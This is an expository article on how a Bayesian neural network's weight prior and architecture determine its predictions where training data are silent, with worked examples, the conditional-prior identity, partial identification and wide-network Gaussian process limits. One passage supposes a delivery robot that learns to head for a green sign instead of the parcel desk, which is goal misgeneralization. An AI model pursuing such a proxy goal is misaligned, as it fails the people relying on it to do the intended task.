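# How the prior decides a Bayesian neural network's predictions where training data are silent

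## Bayesian neural networks and what it means for data to be silent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input such as a photograph, passes it through layers of simple units, and returns an output such as a label. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that gives the right labels on a set of examples. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a probability distribution over the weights, revises it using the examples, and predicts by averaging the network's outputs over the revised distribution. David MacKay and Radford Neal made the approach popular in the 1990s. Its main attraction is that it should show when a prediction is uncertain. For example, a network that reads medical scans should report low confidence on a scan unlike any in its training set.

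Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules unless one adds assumptions. Any network that makes predictions has ended up with some of those rules and not others. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior is the obvious candidate for what determined which ones.

### From prior to prediction

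Here $w$ denotes all the weights together, and $D$ denotes the training data, a list of inputs $x$ with their labels $y$. The *prior* $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before seeing the data. The usual prior draws each weight independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. Arbel and colleagues know of no theoretical reason to prefer the Gaussian, which became the default because it is mathematically convenient.

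The *likelihood* $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels. For a classifier it is a product with one factor per example, each factor being the probability the network gives to the correct label. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one, which gives the *posterior*:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

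To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, the network averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the *posterior predictive*, also called the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a real network, and much of the field's work goes into approximating them. They are easy to compute for a network with a single weight.

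Take the model $y=wx+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$ and the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean $0$ and variance $1$. The formulas for Bayesian linear regression that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out reduce, for one observation $(x,y)$, to a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and variance $v$:

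$$\frac{1}{v}=1+\frac{x^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad m=v\,\frac{xy}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the observation is $x=1$, $y=2$. Then $1/v=5$, so the variance falls from $1$ to $0.2$ and the mean moves from $0$ to $1.6$, most of the way to the value $2$ that would fit the observation exactly. At a new input $x^*=3$ the model predicts $4.8$ with a standard deviation of about $1.4$.

Now suppose the observation is at $x=0$ instead. The terms containing $x$ vanish, so the posterior equals the prior, with mean $0$ and variance $1$, whatever the value of $y$. The model predicts $0$ at $x^*=3$, give or take $3$, and a hundred more observations at $x=0$ would not change that prediction.

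Moving the prior shows how much each prediction depends on it. When the prior mean shifts from $0$ to $5$, the prediction at $x^*=3$ moves by less than $0.04$ after a hundred observations at $x=1$, but from $0$ to $15$ after a hundred observations at $x=0$.

### Averages, single solutions and ensembles

Most neural networks in use don't do this averaging. Standard training approximates the *MAP solution* (maximum a posteriori), the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. This setting maximises $\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)$. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\alpha^2$ plus a constant, which gives the penalty on large weights known as weight decay. The prior therefore affects ordinary training too, though in a different way. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe the MAP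 solution as a crude Bayesian approximation that puts all the posterior mass on a single point.

The point estimate and the Bayesian average give nearly the same predictions when the data tightly constrain the weights, but their predictions differ where the data provide no information. After the observation at $x=0$, the MAP solution is $w=0$, the peak of the prior, and it predicts $0$ at $x^*=3$ with no uncertainty beyond the noise. The Bayesian average has the same central prediction but a spread six times as wide. Izmailov and colleagues show that the two central predictions agree in general for models that are linear in their weights.

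Neural networks are not linear in their weights. If the toy model's output passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the MAP solution still predicts $0$ at $x^*=3$. But the average prediction is now the mean of $\max(0,3w)$ with $w$ drawn from the prior, which is about $1.2$. That number comes from the width of the prior and the shape of the ReLU, not from any observation.

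A *deep ensemble* lies somewhere between the two. It trains several copies of the same network separately from different random starting weights and averages their predictions equally. Researchers disagree about how Bayesian this is. Wilson and Izmailov consider it a good approximation to the Bayesian average, because separately trained copies tend to learn different functions, and averaging near-identical functions adds little. In a small regression problem, they compared 50 such networks with a near-exact answer from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive sampling method whose samples converge to the true posterior. The ensemble's uncertainty between the clusters of data was similar to HMC's, while a less computationally intensive approximation that fits an independent Gaussian to each weight greatly underestimated the uncertainty there.

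Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging for a particular prior. That prior consists of point masses on the trained solutions themselves, so it depends on the data, and it is available only if any distribution is allowed as a prior. Choosing a prior this way is a legitimate statistical procedure, but it can't show what a prior fixed in advance contributes. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also treats an ensemble as a handful of points, then spreads some probability around each.

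For weights that the data do not constrain, the ensemble's behaviour depends on whether training uses weight decay. Weight decay drives such a weight towards zero in every copy, so the copies agree. Without it, as Izmailov and colleagues note, the weight stays at its random starting value. The distribution of starting values then plays the role of the prior in the Bayesian average, whether or not anyone intended it as a prior.

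### Weights are functions

A network's weights matter because they determine the function it computes from inputs to outputs, so drawing weights at random from the prior draws a function at random. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this with the model $f(x)=w_0+w_1x$. A Gaussian prior on the two weights is a distribution over straight lines with various slopes and intercepts. It gives no probability to a parabola, so the posterior cannot contain one, however much data is observed. The same kind of Gaussian on the weights of an image network gives a distribution over functions of images, with quite different properties. They write that the prior over weights, "in isolation, has no meaning"; it acquires meaning when combined with an architecture, the network's layout of units and connections. The resulting distribution over functions is the *function-space prior*.

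Different weights can give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. The simplest is to swap two hidden units along with all their connections. A layer of 256 units has more than $10^{506}$ orderings, all of which compute the same function. A second symmetry applies to units such as the ReLU. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $c$ has no effect on the function if its outgoing weights are divided by $c$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the formula.

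These symmetries create duplicates in the posterior. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) reports training a toy network with two hidden units 10,000 times. The main peak in the resulting distribution of output weights appears twice, once for each ordering of the units. Both peaks represent the same explanation of the data, though they could be mistaken for two competing ones. This is a good reason to judge a prior by the functions it favours and to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the weights alone.

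### Silent directions

A *silent direction* is a change in the weights, or in the function, that leaves every prediction on the training inputs unchanged. Swapping hidden units is a harmless example because it changes no prediction anywhere. The silent directions that matter change predictions on other inputs.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, provides the standard example of silent data. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with the digit in the middle, and the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image. Suppose a network's first layer has 256 units, each connected to every pixel. A given corner pixel then has 256 weights, and the network multiplies all of them by zero on every training image, so any values for them fit the data equally well. As Izmailov and colleagues explain, the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior,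 so each sample from it gives them random values, whereas the MAP solution sets them to zero. The random weights have no effect while the corners stay black, but they affect the prediction if noise makes those pixels nonzero.

With the prior variance of $1/100$ that Izmailov and colleagues used on MNIST, setting a hundred corner pixels to $1$ adds a random total with standard deviation $1$ to the input of every first-layer unit.

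The general principle takes one line. If two weight settings give the training data the same likelihood, that factor cancels from their posterior odds:

$$\frac{p(w_1\mid D)}{p(w_2\mid D)}=\frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}.$$

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues state a version for whole distributions, in which the posterior equals the prior if the likelihood is constant wherever the prior puts its probability. The corner pixels are a particularly simple case because the prior treats each weight as independent of the rest. If the prior makes weights dependent on each other, learning about some of them changes expectations about the others. The data then leave unchanged the *conditional prior*, which is the prior over what the data do not fix, given the values of what they do fix.

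### Three kinds of silence

A flexible network can fit every training example and still do almost anything far from them. Wilson and Izmailov observe that the variety of functions consistent with the data grows with distance from the data. Ideally, uncertainty grows with it. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists this as desirable in any estimation method, and notes that ordinary trained networks tend to be overconfident where data are sparse. Distance alone does not make the data silent, however. In the one-weight model above, an observation at $x=1$ gave us a good deal of information about $x=3$, because the model contains only straight lines. How far information extends from an example depends on the functions the prior allows, so the data usually become silent gradually.

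Data can also be silent because a feature never varies, as with the corner pixels. This silence is exact and easy to locate, and it has little to do with ordinary distance, since a digit with one bright corner pixel is nearly identical to a training image. But even a tiny change in the training inputs can end it. In the one-weight model, if the input were $0.01$ instead of $0$, 60,000 observations would raise the precision $1/v$ from $1$ to $25$ and constrain the weight fairly well.

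In the remaining case, features vary, but always together. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_1=x_2$ in every training example. The data can determine the sum $w_1+w_2$ to any precision without constraining the difference $w_1-w_2$. If the sum is $2$ and the two weights have identical zero-centred Gaussian priors, the MAP solution is $w_1=w_2=1$, since that minimizes the sum of the squared weights. The Bayesian average also includes $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, in proportions set by the prior. For an input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, these four settings predict $1$, $2$, $0$ and $3$. Izmailov and colleagues treat corner pixels and features that vary together as instances of a single condition, that the training inputs satisfy some fixed linear equation.

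Features that vary together are the hardest to notice, because each one alone looks well covered by the data. Such features can involve more than one pixel. In Shift-MNIST, a variant of the MNIST digits, ten pixels in each training image perfectly indicate the digit's class. A network could classify by the digit's shape or by those ten pixels, and both fit the training labels equally well.

### The claim, and why it matters for AI

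The claim to be tested is that where the training data place no constraint, a Bayesian neural network's prediction depends on what the weight prior and the architecture together imply about functions. When the data are exactly silent and the posterior is exact, this follows almost directly because the likelihoods cancel. It is much less clear how far the claim holds for networks that people actually build, because their posteriors are approximate, their data are often nearly silent but seldom completely so, and training may introduce preferences that are not in the prior.

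The same problem arises when a system learns a goal. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in buildings where the parcel desk is always beneath a green sign. "Go to the desk" and "go to the green sign" require the same movements in every training run, so the two goals have equal likelihood given the training data, no matter how many runs are added. In a new building, the sign and the desk are at opposite ends of the hall, and the two goals require the robot to move in opposite directions. If it competently heads for the sign, researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralization*, which means that in new situations a trained agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

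Something other than the data must determine which way the robot goes. The engineers could gather data from buildings where desk and sign are apart, but only if they have thought of the sign. For every coincidence they did not think of, the outcome depends on the prior, the architecture and the training procedure. If it depends largely on the prior, it matters a great deal whether anyone can choose a prior that makes the robot more likely to go to the desk than to the sign.

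## The proof that data leave part of the prior unchanged

If two weight settings fit the training labels equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, because their likelihoods cancel. The same cancellation applies to whole functions and gives an exact formula for predictions at inputs outside the training set.

### The identity

Let $f$ be the function that a network computes. Write $f_X$ for its values at the training inputs and $f_*$ for its values at any other inputs of interest. The weight prior and the architecture together give a joint distribution over both, which splits into two factors:

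$$p(f_*,f_X)=p(f_*\mid f_X)\,p(f_X).$$

The factor $p(f_*\mid f_X)$ is the conditional prior. For each possible set of function values at the training inputs, it gives a distribution over the function values elsewhere.

The proof needs one assumption, that the probability of the observed labels depends on $f$ only through $f_X$. Ordinary regression and classification satisfy it, because the likelihood has one factor per training example and each factor involves only the network's output on that example. Bayes' rule then gives

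$$p(f_*,f_X\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid f_X)\,p(f_*\mid f_X)\,p(f_X)}{p(D)}=p(f_*\mid f_X)\,p(f_X\mid D).$$

Dividing both sides by $p(f_X\mid D)$ shows that the conditional distribution is the same before and after the data, and integrating over $f_X$ gives the prediction:

$$p(f_*\mid f_X,D)=p(f_*\mid f_X),\qquad p(f_*\mid D)=\int p(f_*\mid f_X)\,p(f_X\mid D)\,df_X.$$

So one can sample a prediction by drawing the function's values at the training inputs from the posterior, then drawing its values everywhere else from the prior conditioned on those values. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes Gaussian process prediction in the same way, with the conditional prediction averaged over the posterior of the values at the training inputs because they are not known exactly.

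The proof is slightly more complicated because a network accepts infinitely many inputs. Matthews, Hensman and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* that one cannot integrate over infinitely many function values as if they were a long vector, because infinite-dimensional space has no usable notion of volume. They instead use the ratio of posterior to prior for an entire function, which equals $p(D\mid f_X)/p(D)$. Two functions that agree on every training input therefore have the same ratio, however much they differ elsewhere. Matthews and colleagues assume a Gaussian process prior, but this step does not depend on that assumption.

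The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, helps to locate what the data have changed. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest divergence one can approach by comparing them on finite sets of inputs. For an exact posterior and its prior, the training inputs alone attain this maximum. Given the function's values at those inputs, the posterior and prior have the same conditional distribution for its values at all other inputs, so including more inputs adds no divergence.

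The proof concerns only functions, so it doesn't depend on how the weights encode them. It therefore applies to Bayesian neural networks as it stands, even though many weight settings can give the same function, as Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*.

Some approximate methods impose the factorisation. *Efficient Bayesian Inference of Sigmoidal Gaussian Cox Processes* (2018) replaces the full likelihood with one that depends on a small set of function values, then multiplies the updated distribution over those values by the prior distribution of all other function values conditional on them. Such a method uses the prior to fill in values even at some points with data.

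### More data at the same inputs

Suppose someone collects a thousand more labels for every training input. The likelihood gains many factors, but each still depends only on $f_X$. The posterior over $f_X$ narrows, but the conditional prior given $f_X$ does not change.

In an example Gaussian prior, the function values $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ at two inputs each have mean $0$ and variance $1$, and their correlation is $0.5$. Given $f(a)$, the conditional prior for $f(b)$ has mean $f(a)/2$ and variance $0.75$. Observations at $a$ have noise of variance $1$, and they change the prediction for $f(b)$ as follows.

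| Observations at $a$ | Posterior for $f(a)$ | Prediction for $f(b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| one, with value 2 | mean 1, variance 0.5 | mean 0.5, variance 0.875 |
| 99, averaging 2 | mean 1.98, variance 0.01 | mean 0.99, variance 0.7525 |

No number of observations at $a$ can bring the variance at $b$ below $0.75$, but a single observation at $b$ would bring it down to about $0.43$.

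The prediction at $b$ depends on the data as well as the prior. The data moved its mean from $0$ to nearly $1$, but only through the prior correlation between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. They would have had no effect if that correlation were zero, whereas a correlation of $1$ would let observations at $a$ determine $f(b)$ completely. The one-weight model $y=wx$ is an example of the second case. Its architecture requires $f(3)=3f(1)$, so the conditional prior has no spread and the architecture alone determines how the model extrapolates.

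The conditional prior is therefore like a fixed table of distributions, with one entry for each possible $f_X$. Data change how much weight each entry gets, but not the entries themselves. The marginal distribution $p(f_*\mid D)$ is the weighted average of the entries, so it usually changes.

### Two features that always agree

The effect on predictions is easiest to see in the earlier model $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1=x_2$ throughout training and the data fix only the sum $w_1+w_2=2$. Let the weights now have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and different variances, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Conditioning on the sum gives

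$$E[w_1\mid w_1+w_2=2]=\frac{2v_1}{v_1+v_2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[w_1\mid w_1+w_2=2]=\frac{v_1v_2}{v_1+v_2}.$$

At the new input $(1,-1)$, where the features disagree for the first time, the model predicts $w_1-w_2$. Since $w_2=2-w_1$, this equals $2w_1-2$, so its mean and variance are

$$\frac{2(v_1-v_2)}{v_1+v_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4v_1v_2}{v_1+v_2}.$$

With prior variances of $1$ and $1$, the prediction has mean $0$ and variance $2$. With variances of $9$ and $1$, it has mean $1.6$ and variance $3.6$.

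| Prior on $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Prediction at $(1,1)$ | Prediction at $(1,0)$ | Prediction at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| variances 1 and 1 | 2, no spread | mean 1, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| variances 9 and 1 | 2, no spread | mean 1.8, variance 0.9 | mean 1.6, variance 3.6 |
| variances 1 and 9 | 2, no spread | mean 0.2, variance 0.9 | mean −1.6, variance 3.6 |
| variances 1 and 1, correlation 0.9 | 2, no spread | mean 1, variance 0.05 | mean 0, variance 0.2 |

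All four models agree on every training input, so a test set drawn from the same source would not distinguish them. At $(1,-1)$, their predictions differ even in sign. The ratio of the prior variances determines how much of the label the model attributes to each feature, while their overall size affects only the variance of the prediction. Prior variances of $900$ and $100$ would again give a mean of $1.6$, with a variance of $360$.

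Giving both weights the same prior variance is still a substantive assumption, because its effect depends on the features' units. If someone records the first feature on a scale that makes its numbers three times as large, a weight with prior variance $1$ on the new scale has the same effect as a weight with variance $9$ on the old one. This change of units alone moves the prediction at $(1,-1)$, in the old units, from $0$ to $1.6$.

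*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) discusses a similar model, in which the data have mean $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and the prior puts all its probability on the line $\theta_1=\theta_2$. Knowing the sum then determines both parameters exactly. In the table above, this corresponds to raising the correlation from $0.9$ to $1$, which reduces the variance at $(1,-1)$ to zero. The prediction there would then have no uncertainty, even though the features never disagree in the training data.

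### Partial identification

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone studied it in large neural networks. They call a parameter *identified* if different values always imply different probabilities for the data. In the two-feature model, the sum of the weights is identified, but the individual weights are not. A model is *partially identified* if the data narrow a quantity of interest to a set of values but no further.

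Bayesians initially disagreed about whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior, according to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*. Florens and Simoni recount that Kadane argued in 1974 that it is a property of the likelihood, and is therefore the same for Bayesians and everyone else. Lindley had remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach, a sentence that San Martín and González (2010) call famous in *Bayesian identifiability*. Gustafson opens *Concluding Thoughts* with the passage containing that remark, which also gives the identity in words: if the likelihood doesn't involve a parameter, the distribution of that parameter given the others is the same before and after the data, though its marginal distribution typically changes.

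Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one. However, the marginal prior and posterior are then identical for some quantities. With variances of $9$ and $1$ in the two-feature model, one such quantity is $0.1w_1-0.9w_2$, the difference between $w_1$ and its expected value given the sum. Its mean is $0$ and its variance is $0.9$, both before training and after any amount of it.

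Poirier also warns that improper priors, such as a flat prior over all real numbers, can lead to improper posteriors. If both weights have flat priors, perhaps chosen to avoid favouring either feature, the posterior for $w_1-w_2$ is flat over the whole real line, so the model has no usable prediction at $(1,-1)$.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) states the result in its general form. It divides the parameters into $\phi$, which the data determine in the limit, and $\lambda$, which doesn't appear in the likelihood once $\phi$ is known. For any dataset, the posterior distribution of $\lambda$ given $\phi$ is the same as the prior one. For a network, $\phi$ corresponds to the function's values at the training inputs, and $\lambda$ to whatever else is needed to determine its values elsewhere.

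His main example is a survey that tested 787 people for HIV, with 699 negative results, 52 positive and 36 missing. The unidentified parameter is the proportion of positives among the missing tests. Under a simple uniform prior on the four combinations of result and missingness, this proportion has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 both before and after the survey. If an unlimited sample showed the same proportions, prevalence could be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%, and the posterior would be uniform over that range. Assuming that results are missing at random would instead give a single value, 6.9%.

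The data cannot test the missing-at-random assumption, because for any pattern of observed results some unrestricted model fits just as well. Yet when Gustafson starts with equal odds on the two models, the survey raises the probability of the missing-at-random model to 79%, because the models' priors differ in what they imply about the *identified* parameters. The unrestricted model's prior centres on about half the tests being missing, whereas the missing-at-random model's prior gives every proportion equal weight. Only 4.6% of tests were missing, which favours the missing-at-random model by a factor of 3.7. If half the tests in a large survey had been missing, the factor would have been two thirds, and the probability of the missing-at-random model would have fallen.

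This is consistent with the identity, because given the observed proportions, the odds between the two models are exactly those that the joint prior assigned. But it shows that data can change the probabilities of hypotheses that the data can't distinguish. A posterior can come to favour one of two explanations that fit equally well, and this preference can look like evidence when it reflects how the prior distributed probability.

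Data can also change the shape of the remaining uncertainty without changing its range. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, considers a drug trial in which some participants never take the treatment, some always take it, and the rest comply with their assignment. Nobody observes how the first group would respond to treatment or how the second would respond without it. In one case, the average effect must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If 5% always take the treatment and 35% never do, the posterior is nearly flat over this interval. With 15% and 25%, the interval is the same but the posterior has a much narrower peak in the middle. This extra information typically raises the posterior density at the true effect by just 2.4% compared with knowing the interval alone.

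### Reporting a range instead of a distribution

One response is to report only the set of possibilities that the data allow, without a distribution over it. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, stress that a prior on the unidentified parameter affects which areas inside this set are more likely, even with unlimited data, but doesn't move the set's boundary. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, place their prior only on probabilities that the data identify, then compute the set of economic parameters compatible with those probabilities. Under their conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true set as data accumulate, so the prior's influence on the answer fades.

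This works well for the HIV survey, where a range of 6.6% to 11.2% may be all a health department needs. It is much less useful for the two-feature model, where the possible predictions at $(1,-1)$ cover the entire real line. A flexible network's predictions can be almost as unconstrained at inputs unlike its training data. A more specific answer has to come from the prior or some other assumption.

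San Martín and González make a stronger objection, that the posterior of an unidentified parameter gives only an illusion of learning. They consider three hypotheses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, where every possible observation is as likely under $a_2$ as under $a_3$. One observation has probability $1/2$ under $a_1$ and $1/3$ under $a_2$ or $a_3$. If the prior probabilities are $0.5$, $0.4$ and $0.1$, seeing that observation changes them to $0.60$, $0.32$ and $0.08$. Not seeing it changes them to about $0.43$, $0.46$ and $0.11$. The probability of $a_2$ falls in the first case and rises in the second, but it is always four times that of $a_3$.

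They advise merging $a_2$ and $a_3$ into a single hypothesis, since the data inform only their combined probability. This is sensible for describing the data. But suppose $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the delivery robot's two possible goals, the parcel desk and the green sign. A robot that has to act in a new building cannot merge them, and its choice depends on the four-to-one ratio of their probabilities, which no training run has affected.

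San Martín and González also show that concentrating the prior doesn't remove the problem unless the prior rules out some possibilities entirely. If the data depend only on $|a|$, they can't determine the sign of $a$, even when the prior strongly favours positive values. The sign is identified only when negative values have prior probability zero. An architecture can impose such exclusions. For example, a straight-line model gives parabolas probability zero.

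### Learned scales and models of the inputs

Whether the data are silent about something depends on the whole prior, including any uncertain part. Many Bayesian models use a *hierarchical prior*, in which settings called hyperparameters, such as the prior's variance, have priors of their own. *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2015) makes predictions by integrating over both the hyperparameters and the function's values at the training inputs.

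Suppose two weights share a prior variance, which is either $1$ or $100$ with equal probability. The first weight is attached to a pixel that varies, and the second to a corner pixel that is black in every training image. The corner weight has a mean of zero before and after training, and its overall variance before training is $50.5$. If the data show that the first weight is $10$, a shared variance of $1$ becomes almost impossible, and the corner weight's variance rises to about $100$. If they show that the first weight is $0.5$, the shared variance is $1$ with a probability of about 90%, and the corner weight's variance falls to about $11$.

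So the data have changed the distribution of the corner weight, which had no effect on any training prediction. With a fixed variance, the two weights would have been independent and the corner weight would have kept its prior. The identity still holds under the hierarchical prior because the conditional prior already includes the dependence that the uncertain variance creates between the weights. Florens and Simoni show that in some models with infinitely many parameters, the data can completely determine a hyperparameter that doesn't appear in the likelihood.

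The identity fails when the hyperparameters are fitted to the training data. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* notes that practitioners often choose the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, $p(D)$, because integrating over them is usually intractable. The conditional prior then depends on the data through that choice. Collecting twice as many labels at the same inputs could change the chosen variance, and with it the rule for extending $f_X$ to new inputs.

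The identity also assumes that the likelihood treats the inputs as given. A generative model assigns probabilities to the inputs as well as the labels, so it can learn from facts that an ordinary classifier ignores, such as a corner pixel that is always black. Suppose a model has two equally common labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and assumes that each feature equals $\mu_j y$ plus independent noise of the same variance. Training examples with $x_1=x_2$ now provide information about $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ separately, because the likelihood includes the probability of each feature's value. With enough data the two estimates are equal, the features cancel at $(1,-1)$, and the model gives each label a probability of one half.

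The prior on $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ has almost no influence on that answer. But the answer depends on the features' noise being independent, which is plainly false when the features always agree. Modelling the inputs adds an assumption about how they arise, and that assumption removes the direction in which the data left the prior unchanged.

### Why one perfect solution can gain on another

There is a further complication, because the posterior can shift between two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly, even when every new label comes from the same inputs. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how. It studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Near a perfect solution, the contribution to the posterior before normalisation shrinks roughly as

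$$n^{-\lambda},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\lambda$ measures how quickly the fit worsens nearby. The full result includes a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.

A network with two weights and two perfect solutions, A and B, shows where the power comes from. If moving a distance $r$ in a direction that affects the training outputs lowers the log-likelihood by about $nr^2$, the weights can move about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in that direction before the log-likelihood falls by about 1. That distance is $0.1$ for $n=100$ and $0.01$ for $n=10{,}000$.

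Near A, only one of the two directions affects the training outputs. The weights that fit well form a strip whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Near B, both directions affect the outputs, and the weights that fit well form a disc whose area is proportional to $1/n$, so $\lambda=1$. As $n$ grows from $100$ to $10{,}000$, the strip's area falls by a factor of $10$ and the disc's by a factor of $100$. The mass around A therefore grows tenfold relative to the mass around B, though A and B fit equally well throughout.

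This is consistent with the claim that data leave the odds between equally good solutions unchanged. That claim is about the ratio of the posterior densities at exactly A and B, which never changes. The mass around each solution also includes its neighbours, most of which give slightly different outputs on the training inputs. The data therefore rule out neighbours, and do so faster around B than around A.

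We can give the same explanation using the fixed table of conditional distributions. Among weight settings that misfit the training data by $r$, the prior determines the proportions that lie near A and near B. In this example, the ratio of A's neighbours to B's is proportional to $1/r$. More data don't change that relationship, but they make smaller values of $r$ typical. When $r$ falls from $0.1$ to $0.01$, the ratio rises tenfold.

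Solutions like A are easy to find in neural networks. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. Networks with many unused units therefore tend to have more directions in which the fit stays perfect, and their share of the posterior probability grows with the amount of data. Changing the prior can offset this shift only to a limited extent. A prior with ten times the density around B would cancel A's gain between $n=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, but A would gain another factor of $10$ by $n=1{,}000{,}000$. If A and B extrapolate differently, the average prediction at a new input moves towards A's.

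## What Gaussian weights imply about functions in very wide networks

Where there are no training data, a Bayesian neural network's prediction depends on the conditional prior, which has no known formula for most networks. The main exception is a network with very wide hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights. Its function-space prior approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The conditional prior then has a formula, which can be used to calculate how such a network extrapolates.

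### From many small weights to a Gaussian process

Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in 1996. Take a network with $H$ hidden units, one output and no biases,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x),$$

where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $\phi$ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. All weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and each outgoing weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/H$. For a fixed input, the $H$ terms of the sum are independent draws from one distribution. Each has a variance proportional to $1/H$, so the variance of the sum stays constant as $H$ grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian.

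Extrapolation depends on how the outputs at different inputs vary together. A single unit's contributions at $x$ and $x'$ are related, because they share the same weights, but different units still contribute independently. The multivariate central limit theorem therefore makes $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ jointly Gaussian in the limit, and the same holds for any finite list of inputs. The mean is zero, and the covariance is the kernel

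$$K(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,E\big[\phi(u\cdot x)\,\phi(u\cdot x')\big].$$

With ReLU units, two inputs have a high covariance if the same hidden units tend to be active for both.

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deeper networks. In the limit, the inputs to different units of a layer are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, and therefore independent, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer. The paper's main derivation lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved the harder case in which all layers widen together. At any finite width, the units feeding a deeper layer are not exactly independent, so the proof uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same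 when they are reordered. The proof also requires a continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly, which covers the ReLU and most others in use.

Convergence of the prior to a Gaussian process does not guarantee that the predictions after training converge too. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) credits Hron and colleagues (2020) with proving that the exact posterior also converges to that of the Gaussian process, for regression with Gaussian noise. The paper then proves that, with an odd activation function such as tanh, the best mean-field variational approximation instead converges to the prior as the width grows, even at the training inputs.

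### The kernel and the predictions

Lee and colleagues compute the kernel one layer at a time. Let $d$ be the number of input features, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the biases, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the weights before division by the number of incoming connections. Then

$$K^0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},$$

$$K^l(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,E\big[\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))\big],$$

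where $z$ is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $K^{l-1}$. The expectation involves only the pair $z(x)$ and $z(x')$, so each step needs just three numbers from the layer below: the variance at each input and the covariance between them.

For the ReLU, Cho and Saul had already worked out the expectation in 2009. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the standard deviations of $z(x)$ and $z(x')$, and let $\theta$ be the angle whose cosine is their correlation. The expectation is then $\tfrac12\,s\,s'\,\kappa(\theta)$, where

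$$\kappa(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Multiplying it by $\sigma_w^2$ and adding $\sigma_b^2$ gives the kernel of the next layer.

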